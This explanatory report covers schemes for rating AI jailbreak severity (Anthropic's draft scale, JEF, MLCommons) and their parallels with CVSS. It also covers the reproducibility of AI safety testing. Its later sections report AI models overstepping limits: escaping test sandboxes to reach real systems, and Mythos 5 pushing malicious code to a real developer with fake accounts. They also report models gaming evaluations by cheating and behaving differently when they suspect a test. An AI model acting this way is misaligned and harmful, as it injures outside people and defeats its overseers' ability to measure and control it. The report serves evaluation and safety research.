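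The best defence of the CJS sum is that the scale is roughly logarithmic. If harm depends on how much a jailbreak helps, multiplied by the number of things it works on and the number of people who can use it, then adding the logarithms of those quantities gives the logarithm of the harm. Each extra point therefore multiplies the harm by some factor. This also explains the special rule for capability gain, because if a jailbreak adds nothing, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, and an ordinary sum of logarithms can't express that.

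The defence works only if a point multiplies harm by about the same factor on every axis, which seems unlikely. Under the illustrative bands above, four points make one level. If a level means "four times more serious", then one point multiplies seriousness by about 1.4, and moving a technique from complete secrecy to full publicity makes it four times more serious. That looks too low even if only a tiny share of people would misuse the technique, because publication could raise the number who know it from a handful to millions. Different bands would give different figures, but any equally weighted sum counts the full range of publicity the same as the full range of breadth.

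Two jailbreaks with the same total score can be very different. A secret technique that greatly helps experts, with a 4 for capability gain and a 1 for discoverability, gets the same total as a famous one that helps them slightly, with a 1 and a 4. This matters less if the scale is only used to decide which jailbreaks need immediate attention. It would matter more if a regulator attached duties to a level.

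### When raters disagree

The draft has no procedure for settling disagreements. It does not say who makes the final rating, whether a second rater should check it, or how the person who reported a jailbreak can appeal. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, but Anthropic reviews the submissions itself.

Developers and outsiders already argue about severity. FAR.AI tests models for several frontier developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's head, Gleave, and co-authors, reports that these companies listen but dispute severity, set their own timelines for fixes and do not guarantee to act on any finding. A common vocabulary would make these arguments clearer because both sides would at least have to state which axis they disagreed about, but the developer would still make the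 final decision.

People scoring software flaws can disagree even when the criteria are fairly concrete. In one comparison published by NIST, two scorers using CVSS on the same flaw agreed on five of eight items and differed on the rest, including whether an attack required a user to do anything. The CJS axes require broader judgements, such as whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert.

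Because discretion can only raise a level, a developer that finds a rating too high cannot ask for the level to be lowered at the end. It has to argue about the axis scores, and a zero for capability gain settles the dispute in its favour. A government that finds a rating too low can argue about the scores or ask for the level to be raised. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed giving the government a larger role, in which it would receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and calibrate its response. The government would then have the final say in disputes, even in a case like the one in June, where it was itself a party.

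### What the scale leaves out

The scale covers only cyberattacks. Extending it to biology would take more than new examples, because some of its assumptions would not hold. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which usually makes sense because defenders can patch that vulnerability. A technique that reliably got help with a single dangerous pathogen would be just as narrow, but one pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Log4Shell reasoning may not apply either, since a dangerous biological method does not become harmless once it is well known.

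The scale also applies only when an attacker jailbreaks a model, so it would not apply if a model broke into a computer system while carrying out an ordinary task. It doesn't account for where a company uses a model either. Resilient Cyber argued that the same technique poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can act on its own inside a company's production systems. Anthropic's axes give both the same score unless a rater uses discretion to raise one.

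The draft does not require a response at any severity level or set a deadline for a fix. It also does not weigh a fix's side effects, although the June fix made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. Two jailbreaks of equal severity could call for different responses if blocking one of them would also block something defenders use every day.

### Other ways of scoring jailbreaks

Several other scores have similar names and measure different things. The closest is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, because it also rates individual techniques. It has four inputs: the share of tested vendors affected, the share of models affected, the share of harmful subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and the quality of the model's harmful answers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* works through a technique that affects three of five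 vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and gets answers of 80 percent quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10:

| Input | Result | Maximum points | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 3 of 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Models affected | 7 of 10 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Subjects it adapts to | 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Quality of answers | 80 percent | 3 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 10 | 6.95 |

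Three of these inputs are proportions that a tester can count, which makes JEF easier to repeat than the CJS scale. But JEF's formula has no term for what attackers can do already, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. A technique that works on every company's model gets the highest vendor score in JEF. On the CJS scale, the same technique could be rated as a low capability gain because so many models give the same help. JEF mainly measures how widely a technique works, so it would not have answered the question in June of how much harm the technique could do.

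The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, rates systems instead of techniques. Testers grade a system's safety under normal conditions, then grade it again while attacking it with publicly known jailbreaks. The difference between the two scores is the system's "Resilience Gap", which MLCommons reports for each type of hazard and overall. A small gap does not mean that a system is safe. A system that gives safe answers 95 percent of the time normally and 75 percent under attack has a gap of 20 points. One that drops from 60 to 55 percent has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe in both conditions. The benchmark also uses only attacks that would score at the top of Anthropic's discoverability axis, so it cannot detect a weakness that nobody has published. MLCommons (2026) listed reproducible, code-based attacks among its priorities for later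 versions, so that others can check the results.

Other groups also compare models. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, that chance is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it captures some of the drawbacks of caution that the CJS scale leaves out.

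These model scores and a severity rating cannot replace each other. A model that resists almost every attack can still have one critical weakness, and a model that constantly gives way may have only minor ones. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to sell would want both.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a broader project called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system, at version 0.8 when the newsletter Resilient Cyber described it, covers corrupted training data and misaligned agents as well as manipulation of models. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. One of the founding members writes the newsletter and considers AIVSS the natural place for a jailbreak scale.

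### The Frontier Model Forum's rating

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, described it as a CVSS-style system for new AI models that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. Ferreira's headline doesn't mention discoverability, but it may not list every criterion.

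The overlap in authorship makes it plausible that the Forum's rating grew out of the July draft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three drafting partners that Quartz (2026) named, all belong to the Forum, as does Anthropic. So do OpenAI and Meta, according to the announcements listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. If the rating did grow out of the draft, the method has gone from one company and its partners to a body that includes Anthropic's main American competitors.

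But similar criteria don't show that the Forum's proposal is the same scale as Anthropic's. Ferreira's headline mentions neither the five CJS levels nor Anthropic's draft, and it refers to AI jailbreaks in general, whereas the CJS scale covers only cyber. Anthropic was also still calling its framework an early draft after the Forum's proposal appeared. Even with the same criteria, the two scales could rate the same jailbreak differently if they use different baselines, weights or thresholds between levels. The Forum's involvement is good evidence that leading developers want some common rating, but weaker evidence that they have chosen Anthropic's.

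## The software vulnerability score that served as a model

Anthropic took the idea for its jailbreak scale from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been used to rate software flaws for more than twenty years. CVSS began as a voluntary scale but was later used to determine whether merchants passed a security scan and how fast US agencies had to repair their systems. Researchers found that experienced people score the same flaw differently and that many organisations mistake the score for a measure of risk. In June 2026, the same month Anthropic proposed its scale, the US government revoked the directive that had tied repair deadlines to CVSS.

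### From an advisory council to everyday use

In the early 2000s, most software vendors and security organisations scored flaws by their own proprietary methods. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, an early article in IEEE Security & Privacy, said that customers therefore could not feasibly convert one score into another. A company running software from ten vendors had no consistent way to decide which flaw to fix first.

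The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president on protecting critical infrastructure, published a common score for software vulnerabilities in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (October 2004). A team of companies that included Cisco, eBay, Internet Security Systems and Qualys had designed it for the council. The jailbreak scale began in a similar way, with companies drafting it and a government body involved. But the designers of the vulnerability score soon handed their work to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association of teams that deal with computer break-ins. The council asked FIRST to be the score's custodian in 2005, according to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world's most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019).

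The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, probably helped the adoption of CVSS as much as the formula did. It lists publicly known flaws, each with an identifier, a short description and a CVSS score. Anyone can use it for free, so organisations could use CVSS without learning how to score flaws themselves.

### How the score works, and how it changed

In version 3.1, which is still widely used, a scorer answers eight questions to get the "base score". Four are about the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the conditions are, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something. A fifth, called Scope, asks whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three cover harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, where 4.0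 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. The scorer publishes the answers next to the number as a short code, so others can see which answers produced the score.

The base score describes qualities of a software flaw that stay constant over time and across users. Optional scores adjust it for things that change over time, such as whether a patch exists, and for the user's own systems.

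| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2004 | First common score |
| 2 | June 2007 | Spread out scores that had bunched together and corrected rounding problems |
| 3.0 | June 2015 | Added Scope, for damage beyond the vulnerable component |
| 3.1 | June 2019 | Clarified definitions and repeated that severity alone does not measure risk |
| 4.0 | November 2023 | Removed Scope, added optional metrics such as danger to human safety, and introduced names that show which metrics a score includes |

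Version 2 took more than two years. According to FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*, the group tested it by rescoring every flaw in NIST's database and comparing the results with version 1. The new names in version 4.0 address a different problem, which is that readers had often seen only a number. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that CVSS numbers have very different meanings depending on the metrics behind them.

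### How other organisations made the score binding

Neither the advisory council nor FIRST could make anyone use CVSS. The payment card industry was the first large industry to require it, writing version 2 into its data security standard in September 2007. Businesses that handle card data must scan their systems at least once every three months, and a scan of their external systems passes only if it finds no flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

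FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 describes this rule as covering all of a merchant's computing systems, which is broader than the current rule. *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the card standard, says the 4.0 limit applies only to external scans and internal scans have a separate requirement. The council also overrides the score for some flaws. Default passwords cause an automatic failure. In *How would an identified Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability affect a company's*, the council tells scanning companies to ignore flaws that only let an attacker knock a system offline, since these don't expose card data.

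More than 96 percent of listed flaws score at or above the limit of 4.0, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, so in practice the rule comes close to requiring fixes for everything except denial-of-service flaws.

The US government attached repair deadlines to the scores. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to repair critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days. In 2019 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced that order with a directive, *BOD 19-02*. It gave agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones, counting from when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan explaining the delay.

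Both sets of rules relied on a particular scorer, the NVD, as well as a scale. CISA took its severity ratings from the NVD and used its scanning tools' ratings only when the NVD had none. According to Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, card scans also use the NVD's score first, and the scanning company calculates its own only if there is none. A merchant therefore can't pass by persuading its scanning company that a flaw deserves 3.9. Praetorian's order of preference runs from CVSS version 3.1 back to version 2 and leaves out version 4.0, an example of how slowly a rule can follow the standard it depends on.

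The card industry had been enforcing CVSS for more than eight years when the International Telecommunication Union adopted version 3.0 as an international standard in March 2016. CVSS was already a de facto standard, because a merchant that ignored it could lose its compliance status.

### Different scorers, different scores

A rule with a cut-off at 4.0 or 9.0 depends on scorers agreeing which side of it a flaw falls on. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of whether they do. It surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work, with an average of six and a half years' experience. Each participant read descriptions of four real flaws and scored them with version 3.1.

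Participants split about 60 to 40 on Scope for all five flaws on which the researchers compared it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants agreed somewhat more about a flaw in Google Chrome, where 70 percent said the attack came over the network and 30 percent said it was local. They split 58 percent to about 42 on whether visiting an infected web page counts as the victim doing something, even though FIRST's published examples show that it does.

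These splits can change how soon a flaw must be fixed. Suppose any logged-in user of a web server can exploit a flaw over the internet, without special conditions or a victim's help, and gain complete control of the server's data and service. If Scope is unchanged, the version 3.1 formula adds 5.87 for impact to 2.84 for ease of attack and rounds up to 8.8, which is High. If Scope is changed, the two parts become 6.05 and 3.11, and the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08 and rounds up to 9.9, which is Critical. Under the 2019 directive, the Scope question, which participants compared to a coin toss, would have decided whether an agency had 30 days or 15 to fix the flaw.

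Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws from the first round, mixed in with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68 percent of them changed the severity level of at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, or about 43 percent, which is still a lot for the same person reading the same description.

The study probably overstates how often scorers disagree in general. The researchers chose questions that experts had told them caused arguments. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas more than half said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But the flaws were of very common types, and Holm and Afridi's earlier study of version 2, which mostly used randomly selected flaws, found that 38 percent of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's.

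Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Using the official documentation while scoring did help, but about 30 percent of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to force a low score that felt right. Most participants still called CVSS useful, and over 70 percent intended to keep using it. They seem to have valued the shared vocabulary even when their scores differed.

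### Severity is not risk

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had a more basic objection. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), they argued that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically, and that organisations were misusing its output. CVSS identifies technical severity, they wrote in a passage IBM quoted, but people seem to want to know the risk. Severity is how bad an attack through the flaw could be. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and on what the affected system does. A flaw can be equally severe in a hospital's drug pump and an office printer but pose very different risks.

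*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) points out that the cut-offs between CVSS severity levels are much less sharp than scores given to one decimal place suggest. The designers of CVSS intended scores to be accurate to within half a point. If errors follow a bell curve, a flaw that scores 8.9 has roughly a 60 percent chance of being High and a 40 percent chance of being Critical.

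FIRST agreed about risk and tells users in its guides not to assess it from the severity score alone. The warning had limited effect. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59 percent used CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first, and only 55 percent used the optional scores that account for changing circumstances. Even CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) described the earlier directives as covering "critical risk" and "high risk" flaws, although the ratings behind them measured severity.

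According to the same document, 10,342 of the 18,358 new flaws identified in 2020 were high or critical, an average of 28 a day. Yet attackers had publicly exploited only about 4 percent of all listed flaws. Even if every exploited flaw had been high or critical, only about one urgent repair in fourteen would have closed a hole that attackers were using. In fact, some exploited flaws had medium or low scores, and attackers often chained several lesser flaws together. Half of the exploited flaws came under attack within two days of disclosure, so a 15-day deadline was too long for the flaws that mattered most and unnecessarily short for most of the others.

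### Lists, predictions and decision trees

CISA responded in November 2021 with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It started with 290 entries. Federal agencies had to fix listed flaws faster than before, whatever their CVSS scores. The 2019 directive stayed in force.

A list like this can include a flaw only after someone has exploited it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw and data from security companies that observe attacks. Resilient Cyber reported that an organisation using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with about an eighth of the repair work required when using CVSS.

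Spring and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. The tree is a series of questions that ends in an instruction: defer the repair, schedule it, do it ahead of routine work, or stop other work to do it now. Companies that write patches and organisations that install them get separate trees because they face different choices. The researchers deliberately avoided numbers. They argued that measurement helps when the data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure, and they thought neither was yet true of software flaws.

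| Tool | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How bad could an attack be? | Whether anyone is likely to attack |
| KEV catalogue | Have attackers used this flaw? | Flaws that attackers will use next |
| EPSS | How likely is an attack in the next 30 days? | How important the affected system is |
| SSVC | What should this organisation do now? | Nothing by design, but users must supply facts about their own systems |

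On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which revokes the 2019 one, according to ExecutiveGov. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four factors that now determine deadlines: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The CVSS score is not one of these factors. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

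The NVD still publishes CVSS scores and the card industry still enforces them, but the government no longer sets deadlines by severity score alone.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

CVSS can score some flaws in AI products. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) gives the example of someone tricking a customer service chatbot into revealing another customer's order, which is a breach of confidentiality. Barlow argues that harmful output is different because its severity depends on the product and the audience. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, sells custom severity tables, but the point about CVSS is sound, since CVSS measures damage to a computer system, not what a person might do with an answer.

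The NVD's role is probably the most useful lesson for jailbreaks. CVSS could support binding rules despite inconsistent scoring because the rules specified whose score counted. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent. A public body or association that rated jailbreaks and published its ratings might improve consistency more than better definitions would. As with CVSS, it could also publish the axis scores with each level, so that a developer and a government could see which axes they disagreed on.

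CVSS also shows that an organization that publishes a scale can't control how others use it. FIRST told users for years not to treat severity as risk, but they did so anyway because the number was free and easy to put in a rule. A regulator or a large customer could likewise attach duties to the CJS levels without asking Anthropic. They would be wise to also consider other facts, as CISA eventually did.

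The analogy is weaker because jailbreak scores can go out of date much faster. A software flaw stays the same until someone patches it, so a score from 2021 still describes an unpatched server today. A jailbreak may stop working within days because the developer has retrained a classifier, and its rating on the CJS scale can also fall because a rival has released a stronger model. A database entry would soon mislead people unless someone kept updating it. CVSS's long gaps between versions and slow retirement of old ones would also be problems for a jailbreak scale. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, run in the winter of 2020 to 2021, 13 percent of participants were still using version 2, which FIRST had replaced in 2015. Anthropic did avoid one weakness of CVSS by putting the facts that change over time into the main score, where raters can't skip them.

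Jailbreaks also require decisions from fewer organisations. Thousands of organisations have to install each software patch and need to know which to install first, so there was a large audience for free scores. When someone jailbreaks a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can fix the problem once for every customer. This reduces everyday demand for a shared rating, so more of the demand has to come from governments and the researchers who report jailbreaks. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies.

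A list of known exploited jailbreaks would be harder to compile than the KEV catalogue. Security companies can observe attacks on their customers' networks, but often only the developer can see what people ask its model to do, so the list would depend on developers reporting misuse of their own products. EPSS would be even harder to copy because it is trained on a long record of attacks, and no such record exists yet for jailbreaks. Waiting for evidence of exploitation would also be a poor rule for a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon, because the first confirmed use could be the disaster the safeguards were meant to prevent. The rule is reasonable for software because attackers never use most flaws and victims can usually recover.

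## Getting the same result from different testers

The CVSS scorers who disagreed about a flaw were reading the same description of it. Someone testing an AI model first has to produce the evidence by running the model on tasks, which involves many choices. Two competent testers can make different choices, get different results from the same model, and both be right about what they measured.

### Why results differ

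A model is more likely to succeed at a task at least once if it gets more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
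|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent |

One tester could report a success rate of 5 percent and another 40 percent. The lower figure is more relevant if the attacker's first failure would alert the defender, and the higher one if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

On a benchmark with many tasks, you can't work out a ten-attempt score from a one-attempt average without the results for each task. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others scores 5 percent however many attempts it gets. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving each task also averages 5 percent on one attempt, but its score rises with more attempts. Most models probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

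The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In a public red-teaming competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 0.3 percent of attempts broke the most resistant model and 11.4 percent broke the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 26 percent chance of breaking the most resistant model.

The effect of grading errors also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose the true success rate is 5 percent per attempt, but the grader, which is often another language model, wrongly accepts 3 percent of the failures. The measured success rate is then about 8 percent per attempt, and the measured chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 56 percent instead of 40 percent.

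Elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, has no natural stopping point because a tester can always try better prompts, add tools or let the model work for longer. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Raising the caps also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. A government institute with a large budget may therefore find an ability that a small auditing firm misses.

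The testers may not even have the same model. Companies that host a model sometimes compress it to save memory, or limit how much text it can take in. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from the network of government testing institutes, warns that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

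"Safeguards off" can also mean two things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cyber tests in which the company removed the classifiers and monitoring that normally block misuse but left the models' safety training in place. At other times, Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. The difference matters because a safety-trained model may refuse a task it could do, and a careless tester would record the refusal as a lack of ability.

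Testers who rely on a model's answers to questions can judge it much safer than testers who watch what it does. UK AISI researchers compared the two methods after Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed.

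### Joint tests by government institutes

The network of government institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, a pilot in late 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text, and on its abilities in several languages.

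In the next exercise, in early 2025, institutes tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the automated grader's agreement with human reviewers. Two institutes could therefore use the same grader and still get different errors from it, which makes it harder to compare results across borders.

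A third exercise tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaking sensitive information. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which aimed to build better shared ways of testing agents. The participants were more interested in problems of method than in ranking the models.

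The exercises were mainly for developing methods, so they are weak evidence of how closely the institutes would agree if each tested a new model alone. UK AISI and CAISI have also assessed models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A joint assessment pools the expertise of both institutes, but it produces only one result, so it can't show whether they would have reached the same result separately. Two institutes could check this better by testing the same model without consulting each other and then publishing both sets of scores.

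### The July 2026 best practice document

In February 2026, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's first full guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations.

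The guide says scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for all the models in a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A tester who wants to compare models under the same instructions should keep the prompts constant.

| Choice | What the guide asks for | What it leaves to the tester |
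|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | A record of each change and its effect | How much effort to put in |
| Attempts | Several per question, and a clear statement of how the results are combined | How many |
| Safeguards | A statement of whether they were on or off, with reasons | Which to choose |
| Automated grading | A check against human judgements on a sample | How much agreement is enough |
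| Records | Full logs, with the model version, host and settings | Who else may see them |

The guide is more specific about keeping practice questions out of the final test. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the prompts may fit the quirks of those questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported score. These are rules of thumb, and they make scores on small benchmarks less precise. With 100 questions, only 20 to 30 would count towards the reported score, so one more correct answer would raise it by three to five percentage points.

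The guide mostly makes results easier to interpret, and does less to make them match. Two testers who followed it could still report scores of 5 percent and 40 percent, but a reader could see that one had allowed the model a single attempt and the other had allowed ten. This helps anyone comparing published results. It isn't enough for a rule that requires action at a particular score, because a developer could choose a number of attempts that kept its model below the threshold.

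The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes many of the tests that matter most for frontier models: red-teaming and other safeguard tests, tests of agents, propensity tests and uplift studies. It therefore has no direct bearing on disputes about safeguards, such as the one over Fable 5. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

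### Shared software

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, handles errors, records what happens and can use another model to grade the results. The institute later published dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect. The network's guide recommends using a framework like Inspect or Moonshot, another evaluation tool, because testers who write their own code are more likely to introduce errors that nobody else can trace.

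Shared software makes it much easier to repeat a test. One institute can send another its code and settings instead of a description that the second has to interpret. But testers still make their own choices, and two people using Inspect can give a model different tools or budgets. Sharing a test could also spread a mistake, because everyone who runs a test with a faulty answer key will get the same wrong score.

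### One method applied to four rivals

An outside tester can get comparable results by testing every developer's model itself. FAR.AI did this for its leaderboard in July 2026. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This definition is more exact than Anthropic's, and another tester could apply it without guessing its meaning.

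| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | More than $14,000; none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | More than $14,000; none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

Differences this large probably reflect real differences in protection. Even if the estimate for Grok 4.5 were ten times too low, the model would still be far cheaper to break than the two strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of those two, so their order is unknown.

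The dollar figures are much less certain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that they are based on a low-effort attacker and measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Someone with different tools might also succeed where FAR.AI failed. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time, although Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later.

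FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. This is sensible, since publishing them would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the full test. The comparison therefore shows that one tester can apply one method to competing companies, but not whether a second tester would get the same result. One way to find out would be for FAR.AI to share the withheld attacks with a government institute in confidence.

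FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that at least some developers already defend against in their products, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

### Whether the science is too young to standardise

The main objection to a common method is that AI tests stop working too quickly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was for a time one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to an account the research group Epoch AI gave that September. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a regulator had written a SWE-bench score into a rule, that threshold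 would have come to mean very little.

Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, such as searching for the answers online. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who remove the runs where a model cheated will report lower scores than testers who don't notice the cheating.

Several incidents that came to light the same month exposed a more serious problem, which was that models being tested could reach real systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but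 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review missed a fourth incident because Anthropic's search had overlooked some transcripts.

UK AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never approved it. The Record reported that UK AISI said its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

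These incidents matter for comparability as well as safety. The Anthropic and UK AISI tests were both "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. But one group of models had been told there was no internet, while the other had permission to use it. UK AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default, which makes its new tests safer but may mean their results can't be compared with the old ones.

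### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and whether newer models would do the same. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
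| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, and the two organisations explain this differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI says it can't confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs.

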